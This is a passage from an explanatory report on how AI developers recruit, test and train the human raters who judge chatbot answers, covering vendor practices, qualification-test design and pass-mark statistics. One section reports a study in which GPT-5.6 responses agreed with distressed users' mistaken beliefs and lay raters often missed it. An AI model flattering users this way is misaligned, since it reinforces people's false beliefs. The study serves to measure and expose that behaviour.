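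According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker for Outlier, a subsidiary of the vendor Scale AI, judged responses for factual correctness, conciseness and suitability. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes a wider range of concerns in files that Scale AI accidentally exposed. They included Google manuals on problems such as its chatbot Bard's difficulty with complex questions, standards for expressiveness in Meta's speech data, and an xAI project with 700 prompts for improving conversation.

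Some guidelines are mostly about what a chatbot should refuse to do. Futurism describes a safety document from the vendor Surge AI, last updated in July 2024 and obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, that covers medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexual content. It includes pairs of similar requests that should be handled differently. For example, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but may answer a request for a joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting. Such pairs show raters where to draw the line much more clearly than a definition of hate speech could. But whether to tell the joke is the developer's decision, so these examples teach raters the developer's policy and give them no practice at finding false statements.

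The instruction most likely to reward polish was to rate answers on subjects the raters didn't understand. According to Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which reposts an account of a TechCrunch report, Google told contractors not to skip prompts requiring specialist knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked expertise. Google replied that its raters do many kinds of tasks across its products. The note is useful if Google uses it to send the response to a specialist or to give the rating less weight. Otherwise, a rater who doesn't know physics can contribute little to judging a physics answer beyond an opinion of its tone and layout.

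### Grading criteria written by experts

Developers can avoid some of these problems by replacing the overall judgement with an expert-written rubric for each prompt. Vendors sell both judgements and rubrics. Contrary Research reports that Surge AI's annotators compare responses and explain their choices, while its specialists write grading criteria.

Under a general guideline, raters might judge whether medical advice is accurate, whereas under a criterion for one patient's case they can check whether the response mentions a particular drug interaction. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, breaks the judgement of each response into as many as 30 yes-or-no decisions. Two groups totalling 135 physicians applied the criteria to responses from 11 models on 250 cases, which took far more expert time than most rating projects have available.

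Clear criteria can produce close agreement between experts. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of feedback on writing, two English tutors with five and eight years' experience scored texts using a rubric. Their agreement was at least 0.80 on every criterion and 0.96 on the total score, where 1 is perfect agreement. But these were only two tutors judging writing quality, so their scores don't show that experts using a rubric find the same factual errors.

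Studies on technical subjects often compare experts with a model instead of with one another. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts and an automated judge applied the same criteria to 108 responses about cancer patients. Across 6,075 pairs of ratings, the experts' ratings matched the judge's exactly 80.1% of the time on average. Readers can't tell from this figure who was right when an expert and the judge disagreed, or how often the experts would have agreed with one another.

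Narrow criteria also make judgements more repeatable. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, researchers wrote criteria that each covered a single point and could be understood on their own. They had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 responses five times, and it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criterion checks. The repeated grading measured consistency, not whether the criteria were right.

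Criteria written in advance also cover only the mistakes their writer thought of. For the cyclist's training plan, an expert might require rest days, a gradual increase in distance and advice on food. A response could include all three and still recommend riding without water to build endurance. The expert could add "contains no other false or dangerous advice", but the rater would then again have to search the whole response for errors, with no hint about where to look.

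### Why rules about style are easier to enforce

Suppose a developer notices that raters keep choosing long, flattering answers like A, and writes four new rules: a good response gives the answer first, has no greeting, stays under 30 words and is accurate. The rater who judges by the writing now prefers B, "20 km/h. 60 km took 3 hours", because A breaks the first three rules. The rater now chooses the correct answer, so the new rules seem to have worked.

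Then the model produces response F: "22.5 km/h. That's the average of 15 and 30." Both F and B follow all the style rules. The rater has learned to prefer a different style but still can't tell which answer is right.

A reviewer checking this rater's work would have the same problem. Counting words or spotting a greeting takes seconds and leaves little to argue about, but enforcing "is accurate" means doing the sum again. Reviewers with many tasks will tend to send work back for breaking rules they can check quickly, so raters will learn to pay attention to those rules. This is a prediction from the incentives, not a measured effect, but it fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters agreed much more about refusals, which are easy to see, than about factual errors.

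Guideline writers can make a rule about truth easier to enforce by asking for an action that leaves a record. Instead of "check that the response is accurate", they could write "work out the answer before reading the responses, and write it down". For a factual claim, the rater could record the page they checked, as with Air Canada's phone number. A rater can still miscalculate or choose a bad source, but the reviewer can see the mistake. If the box for the average speed is empty or contains the wrong answer, 22.5, the reviewer knows not to trust the rating, even if it follows the rules on length.

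## Recruiting raters and matching them to tasks

Telling raters to work out the answer before reading the responses helps only if they can. Most adults can answer the cycling question, but far fewer can tell whether a response about cancer treatment has left out a dangerous drug interaction. Developers and their vendors therefore have to find people who know the subject and send them prompts about it.

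### Where developers find raters

Crowd platforms such as Mechanical Turk are the quickest way to recruit raters, because any worker who meets the developer's conditions can take a task. Typical conditions are living in a certain country, speaking a certain language and having a high approval rate, which is the share of past tasks that customers accepted. The approval rate is easy to use because the platform already records it, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Checking a judgement can take as long as making it, so customers have little reason to reject work that looks plausible.

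Google also recruits raters through data vendors. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that one of them, the Hitachi subsidiary GlobalLogic, had about 1,400 raters on its Google contract in May 2025. Ricardo Levario had just left a career in elementary schools when a recruiter looking for teachers contacted him on LinkedIn in 2023. He became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. By that summer, GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week and paying staffing agencies to find more. In June 2024, The Christian Science Monitor described recruiters at some 90 outside contractors, many of them competing for GlobalLogic's business. With so many companies involved, Google probably knows little about how any particular rater was chosen.

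Developers also hire some specialists directly. These specialists can ask the people who wrote the guidelines what a rule means, but no developer can employ an expert in every subject users ask about.

Specialist marketplaces fill this gap by recruiting people by profession and contracting them out one project at a time. Bianet names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as the main ones. The expertise they seek varies widely, and 凤凰网 mentions advertisements for chefs, archivists, private detectives and an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

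### One applicant's route into Mercor

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment company that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology firms. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it switched to supplying them. By April 2026 it was placing tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

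Katya, the worker in Dzieza's feature who wrote prompts and later judged conversations, had moved from freelance journalism into content marketing, where AI had automated much of the work. She saw a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting work from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, which asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI named Melvin. She thought this looked like a scam and closed the tab.

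A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply, looked up the company and did the interview. The interviewer, Melvin, was a man's voice with no face. It asked specific questions about her CV, which it seemed to have read. Contrary Research describes Mercor's interviewer as a tool for structured video assessments of about 20 minutes.

Mercor emailed her an offer several weeks later. She had to sign a contract, go through a background check and install monitoring software. The offer for her next project came at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with instructions to sign the contract and join an introductory video call 45 minutes later.

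Her account mentions no trial rating at any stage. Mercor knew her work history and how she talked about it, which is useful for choosing someone to judge tone. But many of the conversations on that second project seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English, who might well ask a chatbot to explain a grammar rule. Mercor could not tell from her CV or a conversation about it whether she would look the rule up. An AI interviewer could show candidates a flawed explanation and ask what was wrong with it, which would be much more informative than another question about their career.

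### What the work pays

Pay affects who applies, and advertised rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs compared the median hourly rates that platforms advertised between 7 November and 4 December 2026.

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
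| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

Part of the gap is geographical, because platforms hire in different countries, but a gap remains among jobs open to US residents. For those jobs in the broad category of law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24. The jobs may also differ in difficulty, and some involve writing rather than rating.

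A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee many hours. *The work of helping AI destroy work*, a New York Times article republished in The Star in August 2026, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages a little over $133 each per day, or about three hours' work at the $45 hourly rate in Katya's advertisement.

Employers sometimes pay little extra for a degree. In 2025, GlobalLogic's general raters started at $16 an hour, while its super raters got $20 or more for the same kind of work. Raters it hired through agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

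Workforce figures are hard to compare. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, whereas Mercor's figure of about 30,000 counts the professionals who work on its platform in a week. Both figures come from Dzieza's feature, published by 10 March 2026, when *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Almost Social, 2026) quoted it. A union organizer estimated in 2025 that as many as 12,000 people worked on Google's AI through seven to ten contractors.

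### What developers disclose

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. One of his ten questions was how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters. Nearly all the answers came from papers published in 2022 and 2023.

OpenAI recruited the InstructGPT contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, and screened them on sample tasks. About half were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and around 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

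Anthropic was looser in its early work, mainly hiring US workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status, which Amazon gives for a good record on the platform. It then picked those who did the most work, without filtering them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality. It hoped that a varied crowd would judge well collectively. That can work when people make different mistakes, but it doesn't help when most of them overrate confident writing. Choosing the workers who did the most may also favour those who spend the least time checking.

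Meta described testing annotators for Llama 2 on their reading, their writing and their understanding of its guidelines. Chalkidis couldn't tell whether these tests applied to the people who compared responses or only to those who wrote examples.

After that, the companies disclosed very little. Chalkidis found nothing further about hiring in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, much as its September 2026 system card does. Google's first Gemini report says that some projects considered raters' gender, age and ethnicity, but gives no details of screening or training. The documents for Google's open Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen have no information on the subject.

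Chalkidis suggests reasons besides secrecy: companies now write more about new capabilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and increasingly train on model-generated data. Whatever the reason, outsiders can't tell whether a pharmacist or a history graduate judged a model's answers about medicines.

### Degrees as a stand-in for checking

A physics degree is good evidence that a rater could find the error in a physics answer, but much weaker evidence that they will find it late in a shift, when the answer looks fine and they have more tasks to do. Many errors can also be found without a degree. A historian who trusts their memory may miss a false date that a rater who never went to university would catch by looking it up.

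Wu and Aji didn't choose their experts for knowledge of the topics, but the experts still judged the planted errors far better than the crowd did. This suggests that the experts read more carefully.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay readers notice when a response reinforces a mistaken belief, as people with clinical training might be expected to. They collected GPT-5.6's responses to Reddit users who were upset or wanted advice. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care about them, for example, a response can comfort the writer, suggest another explanation, or agree that the friend doesn't care. Agreeing may feel supportive while making a mistaken belief stronger.

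Two experts from a university counselling programme used a checklist to mark whether each response did things such as agree with the user's interpretation or comfort the user. 94 American adults recruited through Prolific did the same with a simplified checklist. About three of these lay raters judged each response, and the researchers used the majority judgment. When both experts had marked some form of agreement with the user's interpretation, the lay majority also marked it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). When both experts thought it was absent, the lay majority wrongly marked it 14% of the time. Lay raters noticed comforting much more often (86%), but they also marked it in 41% of the cases where the experts thought it was absent.

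A developer who asked raters only which response was more helpful wouldn't have learned about this problem. The researchers told the model to write some responses as a friend and some as a therapist. The friend's responses agreed with users more often, yet lay raters scored the two kinds almost equally for helpfulness (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4).

This is decent evidence that lay raters overlook something, but weaker evidence that the experts were right. The experts agreed only moderately about these cases (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the 60% figure excludes the cases that divided them. Agreeing with a user also isn't always a mistake, since the friend may really have behaved badly. Practice could explain some of the difference too, because each expert marked at least 60 responses, while each lay participant saw only three.

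The study also gives developers a reason to question whether to hire lay raters for this task. Two automated judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, came closer to the experts' average on agreement with the user (0.63 and 0.65) than the lay average did (0.41).

### NVIDIA's specialist pools

NVIDIA has disclosed far more about its raters than the companies in Chalkidis's survey have recently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 preference comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA divided the prompts into four groups and set a different entry requirement for raters in each.

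| Pool | Extra requirement | Vendor | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | Scale AI | 18,638 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | 4,918 |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | 8,857 |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | Translated | 8,063 |

Three to five raters judged each pair independently. They could use a search engine to check facts but weren't allowed to use a language model. The multilingual group covered 13 languages, and raters had to penalize responses in the wrong language.

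These requirements are sensible, but the published results don't show how much they helped. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, along with quality control and filtering, for the high agreement among raters. Yet agreement was 0.894 in the STEM pool and 0.896 in the general pool, which had no such requirement. The STEM prompts may have been harder, in which case raters without degrees might have agreed less on them. NVIDIA also calculated these figures after discarding the judgements that differed most from the others, which could include a chemist's judgement if only the chemist had noticed a wrong formula. To find out whether the degrees mattered, NVIDIA would have needed both pools to judge the same STEM responses, including some with known errors.

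The choice of vendor may also have affected the ratings. Scale AI's raters usually said that one response was clearly better, while Translated's more often called the difference slight. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also point out that the multilingual prompts were probably easier and the responses therefore closer in quality.

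### Prompts outside a rater's expertise

Sorting prompts into pools doesn't catch every mismatch, so NVIDIA told raters to flag and skip some tasks. Raters outside the code pool had to skip prompts that required reading or writing more than trivial code, even if the code appeared in only one of the responses. Raters in the three English-language pools had to skip prompts that required fluency in another language.

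No pool rated requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This kept unqualified opinions out of the data, but a reward model trained only on this dataset has no direct examples of good and bad advice in fields where errors can do serious harm.

In December 2024, Google moved in the opposite direction with the GlobalLogic contractors who rated responses from its chatbot Gemini. Engadget, citing internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen, reports that the contractors were originally told to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new rule, they were to rate the parts they understood and add a note. They could skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone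 better".

Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes a reply from Google spokesperson Shira McNamara. She said that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help Google measure how well its systems are working. Google also told Engadget that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters are to judge only the parts they understand.

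That is a fair defence if Google keeps scores for format separate from scores for accuracy. If it averages the two, a model could seem to improve at physics because its wrong answers had become easier to read. Using ratings only for measurement doesn't remove this risk, since developers use measurements to decide what to change and what to release.

The old rule was imperfect too, because it relied on raters to recognize what they didn't know. A rater who judges answers by the writing would never skip the cycling question, because it looks easy. Raters paid by the task also have a reason to skip prompts that take a long time to check. A vendor can reduce both problems by sorting prompts by subject before raters see them, as NVIDIA did, and letting raters skip only those sent to the wrong person.

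## Building and scoring a qualification test

A physics degree doesn't show whether someone will check a physics answer that looks fine. To find out, a developer can give candidates responses with known faults and hire those who find enough of them. To build such a qualification test, the developer has to choose the items, settle the right answer to each, set a pass mark, decide whether people who fail can try again, and keep the answers from leaking.

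### Matching the researchers' judgement

OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors by four criteria, which Ouyang and colleagues list in an appendix.

| What the candidate did | How OpenAI scored it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content | Agreement with the researchers' flags | 75% |
| Ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
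| Wrote responses to sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced answer | Researchers' average rating | 6 out of 7 |
| Named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | Researchers' judgement | None |

The researchers used the cutoffs as guides and made the final choice by judgement, from anonymized results. They asked the last question because they wanted a team that could recognize sensitive speech about many groups, but couldn't legally hire people by demographic characteristics.

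The researchers used their own judgments as the answer key. This makes sense for sensitive content, because the developer decides what counts as sensitive and needs raters who will apply that decision. It is riskier for rankings, because a candidate who noticed a false claim the researchers had missed would have lost marks. The researchers may not have agreed closely among themselves. In an earlier project on summaries, which the paper cites for comparison, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, slightly below the 75% cutoff for candidates.

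OpenAI wanted people who would notice harmful responses and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. None of the four criteria separately measured whether a candidate could find a factual or reasoning error, so a developer who copied this test to choose raters for accuracy would learn little about that ability.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without testing them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed the test. The lower agreement among tested raters may not be a bad sign, because people chosen for noticing different kinds of sensitive content could well disagree more often. Agreement rates also don't measure how often either group was right.

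In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind taught raters the task before testing them. The raters judged the feedback that language models gave on short stories, including whether it addressed a story's biggest problem, and the researchers found that raters needed specific training for this. Each rater worked through a tutorial with detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories picked at random from a set that experts had already annotated. The paper doesn't give the pass mark.

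Giving the tutorial before the test makes a failure more informative, because the candidate can't blame unfamiliar terms. But three stories is a small sample, even with several questions about each, and a candidate who happens to get three easy stories will look better than they are.

### Choosing items that polish alone can't pass

Test builders often start with questions about the guidelines. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project on how natural model responses sound in 47 language varieties, gave raters a quiz that combined true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the guidelines with sample ratings. Guideline questions are easy to score and catch people who haven't read the instructions. However, a candidate can know that accuracy comes before tone and still miss the error in response A, the well-written wrong answer to the cycling question.

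Sample ratings are a better test of this, but only if the right answers aren't also the best written. Suppose a developer collects 40 preference comparisons and sets the pass mark at 75%. In 30 of them, the better response is also more polished. This could easily happen by accident, because a stronger model tends to write better and get more answers right. The other 10 are reversed items, in which the worse response is more polished, as in the cycling pair. Four candidates take the test, and the second is always right on the items they check.

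| Candidate | Ordinary items (30) | Reversed items (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the more polished response | 30 | 0 | 30 (75%) |
| Checks half the items, goes by polish on the rest | 30 | 5 | 35 (88%) |
| Checks every item and is right 80% of the time | 24 | 8 | 32 (80%) |
| Always picks the plainer response | 0 | 10 | 10 (25%) |

The first candidate passes without finding any errors. The second checks only half the items but gets the highest total, so a developer hiring from the top of the list would choose this person over the one who checks everything. When the reversed items are scored separately, the careful candidate ranks first among the three who pass, with 8 against 5 and 0 for the other two.

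More reversed items help, but the test still needs a separate score for them. If 20 of the 40 items were reversed, the first candidate would get 50% and fail, but the second would get 30 out of 40 and pass. Having more reversed items would also make the separate score less dependent on luck. With 10 of them and a pass mark of 7, the candidate who checks half the items at random would pass that part about 17% of the time, compared with 6% for 20 items and a pass mark of 14. The developer shouldn't reverse every item, though, because then the fourth candidate would get full marks by choosing whichever response looked worse.

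Tests that ask candidates to find faults also need some sound items, or anyone who marks everything as faulty will pass. *SafeTutors* (2026), a project that tests AI tutors, gave undergraduates ten science questions to classify. Five were sound and five had factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty. The pass mark was 8, so a student who called every question faulty would score 5 and fail. However, a student who accepted all the sound questions but caught only three of the faulty ones would pass with a detection rate of 60%. A student who caught all five faulty questions but rejected two sound ones would also score 8, with a false alarm rate of 40%. These two students would make very different raters, but the difference would show only if sound and faulty questions were scored separately.

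Asking candidates to explain their choices helps reveal when they chose correctly for the wrong reason. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), every rater completed ten trial tasks with the same structure as the real ones and justified each choice in writing. For the cycling pair, "B is more concise" and "A ignores that the slower ride took longer" both support choosing B, but only the second shows that the candidate found the error.

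Candidates can also show what they noticed by correcting a response. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, had candidates rate responses for qualities including factual correctness, edit flawed ones, and write a better answer when a response was inadequate or wrong. The editing task covered grammar, spelling, syntax and style, so candidates had to show in the other parts of the test that they could correct factual errors.

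A test can give good writing even more weight. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests, although, as Chalkidis points out, they may not have applied to the people who compared responses. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on its first section to continue. That is a reasonable requirement for people who write example responses, which Meta also wanted, but using it to choose raters for accuracy would exclude someone who is good at physics and poor at punctuation. The published accounts of the InstructGPT, Llama 2 and *MENLO* tests don't mention reversed items or a separate score for finding errors.

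### Planting errors that look real

The best errors for a test are probably ones that models have made. A developer can give its model questions with known answers, keep the wrong responses, and pair them with right ones. To make a reversed item, an editor then improves the writing of the wrong response and makes the right one plainer. The right response must still be clearly better under the guidelines. If it is too terse for the user to follow, a candidate may be justified in choosing the other.

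Changing a fact in a correct response is quicker but can make the error too easy to find. If someone changes 20 to 25 in a correct solution to the cycling question, "60 km took 3 hours, so the average was 20 km/h", anyone who divides 60 by 3 will find the mistake. The error in Response A is harder to find because the arithmetic is right and only the reasoning is wrong. Edits can also leave traces, such as a new date that the next sentence contradicts. Rewriting both responses after planting the error reduces the risk that candidates learn to spot the editing.

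Planting errors lets the developer control which kinds appear. Rashkin and colleagues started with 326 stories and damaged each one in three ways. They swapped two neighbouring sentences, deleted one sentence, or had a program translate the story into German and back ten times. In one story, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take their photograph. After the repeated translation, "They obliged" became "You hesitated".

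The models that wrote the feedback missed some kinds of damage much more often than others. They judged 13% of the retranslated stories perfect, 15% of those with swapped sentences, and 21% of those with a missing sentence, almost the same as the 23% for unchanged stories. Park and colleagues found that human raters also tend to overlook omissions. A test made entirely of altered names and dates would be easier than the job and would not measure whether a candidate notices omissions.

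Rashkin and colleagues caution that results might differ for naturally occurring errors. A developer can check this by including both natural and planted errors in a trial of the test. If people who do well on one kind do badly on the other, the planted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones.

### Checking the answer key

Planting an error doesn't guarantee that the answer key is right. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, human raters reviewed stories that a model had labeled perfect. They agreed with the label only 58% of the time for untouched stories, which means that many of the supposedly sound stories had problems too. They also agreed 42% of the time for stories with a missing sentence, which suggests that some deletions did little harm. Whether a story is good enough is partly a matter of taste, and the raters' agreement with one another was just 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect.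 A developer who treated every changed story as faulty and every unchanged one as sound would wrongly mark down some good candidates who had read carefully.

Factual items allow a firmer answer key. Two people who know the subject can each work out the answer before seeing the responses, and record the calculation or source they used. If they reach different answers and can't find out why, they should drop the item. For the items they keep, they also need to read both responses in full, because the one they meant to be correct may contain another error. Trying the test on people whose work the developer already trusts can reveal further problems. If the strongest of them keep missing an item that weaker candidates get right, the key is probably wrong.

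Some developers instead base the answer key on what people agree on. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four test questions on which raters in an earlier round had agreed strongly. The task was to label interview quotes by theme, such as "Family & Friends" for a remark about urging relatives to vaccinate their children, and few people would dispute that label. With the cycling pair, though, most earlier raters might have chosen A, and the test would then penalize anyone who did the division.

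In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) show how a test can select people who agree without ensuring that they are right. They gave 200 Mechanical Turk workers three articles, each with a summary. For each summary, workers answered six yes-or-no questions on points such as grammar, repetition and faithfulness to the article. The researchers' own answers were the key, and workers could pass with one mistake. All the workers had approval rates of at least 99% on more than 1,000 past tasks, yet 62 failed a simple check that they were reading the instructions. Only 26 passed the test, and 12 of those finished a longer rating task that took about an hour.

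On that longer task, some pairs of these workers agreed with each other much more closely than three researchers did. But when Zhang and colleagues compared workers' judgements with experts' on a subset of the data, they found less agreement than they had hoped and concluded that the workers needed further training in correctness. The test's content may be part of the reason, since at most three of its answers concerned faithfulness. A worker who answered those by coin toss and got everything else right would still have passed at least half the time.

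### Setting the length and the pass mark

Even with good items and a correct key, many weak raters pass a short test by luck. If a candidate has the same probability *p* of getting each item right, the chance of getting exactly *k* right out of *n* is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The chance of passing is the sum of these probabilities for every score from the pass mark up. Both tests below have a pass mark of 75%.

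| Candidate's true accuracy | Passes with 15 of 20 | Passes with 45 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 65% | 25% | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 87% |

The longer test passes about a quarter as many weaker raters as the shorter one and rejects fewer good ones.

How much this matters depends on who applies. If half the candidates have 65% accuracy and half have 80%, the weaker ones make up about 23% of those who pass the short test and 7% of those who pass the long one. If nine in ten candidates are weak, as might happen with an open call on a crowd platform, those shares rise to about 73% and 40%. Even the longer test then produces a rather poor team, so the developer should recruit more selectively or set a higher pass mark.

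A higher pass mark can exclude good candidates. In the third Llama 2 test, candidates graded and ranked responses in 31 questions, and passed if they matched the Meta team's preferences on more than 26. A candidate who would match the team 90% of the time in the long run would pass about 81% of the time, while one who would match it 80% of the time would pass only 23% of the time. This rule works well if the developer needs raters who share the team's preferences very closely. But if the answer key contains two or three mistakes, the rule mostly excludes the candidates who got those items right.

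Published pass marks vary widely. *MENLO* used 80%. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) gave workers a quiz on definitions before they started, and later removed only those who matched experts on fewer than 30% of the test questions hidden among their tasks. The pass rate isn't a good guide to a test's difficulty. In *SafeTutors*, 24 of 33 crowd workers passed a ten-item test, while 26 of 200 candidates passed Zhang and colleagues' test. The *SafeTutors* test may have been easier, or its candidates may have been better.

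Developers keep tests short mainly to save money. Zhang and colleagues spent $514, or about $43 for each worker they kept. They paid $1 for the qualification test, or $2 an hour by their own figures, and such low pay may have discouraged people from taking care. Sixty comparisons at three minutes each would take three hours, which costs $60 per candidate at $20 an hour. That is little for someone who will judge thousands of responses but a lot for a project that lasts a week. A developer can save some of this by giving everyone 20 items, rejecting the clear failures, and giving the rest another 40.

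### Deciding on retakes

Unlimited retakes undo the benefit of a careful pass mark. A candidate with 65% accuracy has a 25% chance of passing the 20-item test on the first attempt and a 57% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if the items are new each time and the candidate doesn't improve. With the 60-item test, the chance over three attempts is about 18%.

Some people fail for reasons that are easy to fix, such as misreading the scale, so refusing all retakes would be wasteful. Whitehouse and colleagues sent raters who scored below 80% for more training. A second attempt makes sense after such training if the items are new, because repeated items mostly test whether candidates remember which ones they got wrong. The developer can limit the effect of luck by counting both attempts together instead of keeping the better score.

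### Keeping answers and tricks from spreading

Leaked answers can do more damage than a badly chosen pass mark. If the answers to 10 of the 20 items leak, a candidate with 65% accuracy needs only 5 of the other 10 to pass, and does so 91% of the time instead of 25%. Someone who guesses on every remaining item passes 62% of the time. The developer would see scores rise and might conclude that its recruiting had improved.

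Drawing each test at random from a larger pool makes it less useful for candidates to share answers. If every candidate gets 60 items from a pool of 600, any two candidates will have about 6 in common, so memorizing a friend's answers helps little. Rashkin and colleagues drew their quiz stories at random, and *SafeTutors* took its test items from a pool kept out of the main benchmark. This method only works if the pool is large, and verifying 600 answers is expensive.

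Coaching can spoil a test even if nobody passes on an answer. Candidates who hear that the better written response is usually wrong can do well on a test with too many reversed items, but the tip gets them only 50% if half the items are reversed. Advice such as "work out the answer before you read the responses" is fine because it works just as well on the job. Vendors have an incentive to coach because they earn money by supplying raters who pass, so it helps if the developer writes the final test and doesn't show it to the vendor. For *MENLO*, the vendor prepared practice quizzes and its own qualification quizzes, and Meta's researchers wrote further tests.

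A newer problem is that candidates can use chatbots to answer the test. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) describes a ten-question test of background knowledge for people who would judge videos about research papers. Its instructions forbid language models, search engines, websites, books and notes. Those rules are reasonable for a test of what people already know, but raters who check facts have to look things up, and a test that banned search would measure their memory instead of that skill. A ban on language models is easier to justify, because a developer who wanted a chatbot's verdict could ask the chatbot directly instead of paying a rater to pass it on.

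Candidates who take a test at home can ignore either ban. The developer can hold the test on a supervised call, or ask candidates afterwards to explain a few of their answers aloud. It can also try each item on current chatbots and prefer those they get wrong, which are often the ones where a human rater is most useful. These items go out of date as models improve, so the developer must add new ones regularly. If candidates do much better on the old items than on new ones that trusted raters find equally hard, the old answers have probably leaked.

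## Training raters and calibrating them against each other

A candidate who passes a qualification test can find some errors, but may not know how heavily the developer wants errors to count relative to tone or length. Developers train new raters to apply the guidelines and, ideally, to get better at finding errors. They often combine this training with calibration, in which raters judge the same items, discuss their differences and adjust until they apply the guidelines the same way.

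### How trainers teach the task

Training normally begins with the guidelines, but some raters won't read them. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, studied crowd workers who judged search results for an online retailer, and expected many of them to look at the instructions only after learning they had made a mistake.

Explained examples show raters how a rule applies to a real response. With the cycling pair, a trainer would point to "they count equally" in response A and explain that the slower ride took twice as long. This shows raters where they might miss an error, which a definition of accuracy can't do. But following someone else's explanation is much easier than finding the error alone, so raters also need practice.

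Practice works best when raters learn of their mistakes immediately, before a misunderstanding becomes a habit. Le and colleagues' workers had to complete 20 practice items before they could earn anything. After each mistake, the software showed the right answer and explained why it was right. More practice items then appeared among the paid ones, five for every 20. This method can only teach what is in the answer key, so if the key wrongly gives A for the cycling pair, raters will learn to choose A.

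Trainers also ask raters to justify their judgements in writing, so that they look for a reason before they commit to a score. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a university course whose instructors wrote justifications for most of the scores they gave to students' research proposals. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which raters highlighted the words in a response that supported each score. Highlighting is harder to fake than a written reason, because a rater who chose one response for being shorter can write that it "seems more accurate", but can't highlight the faulty clause in the other response without finding it.

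Group discussion is for cases that the guidelines don't settle. The instructors in Zyska and colleagues' study met to discuss difficult proposals, and the course gives later instructors a recorded calibration video and a set of examples. Passing on the group's decisions in a recording takes little effort, but it gives a newcomer who thinks the group got something wrong no way to object.

### Warning raters about mistakes or showing them the standard

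Psychologists were comparing ways to train raters decades before chatbots existed, in studies of people who rate employees' job performance. These raters tend to be too generous (leniency) and to let one strong impression affect every rating (the halo effect). In rater-error training, trainers described these patterns and told raters to avoid them.

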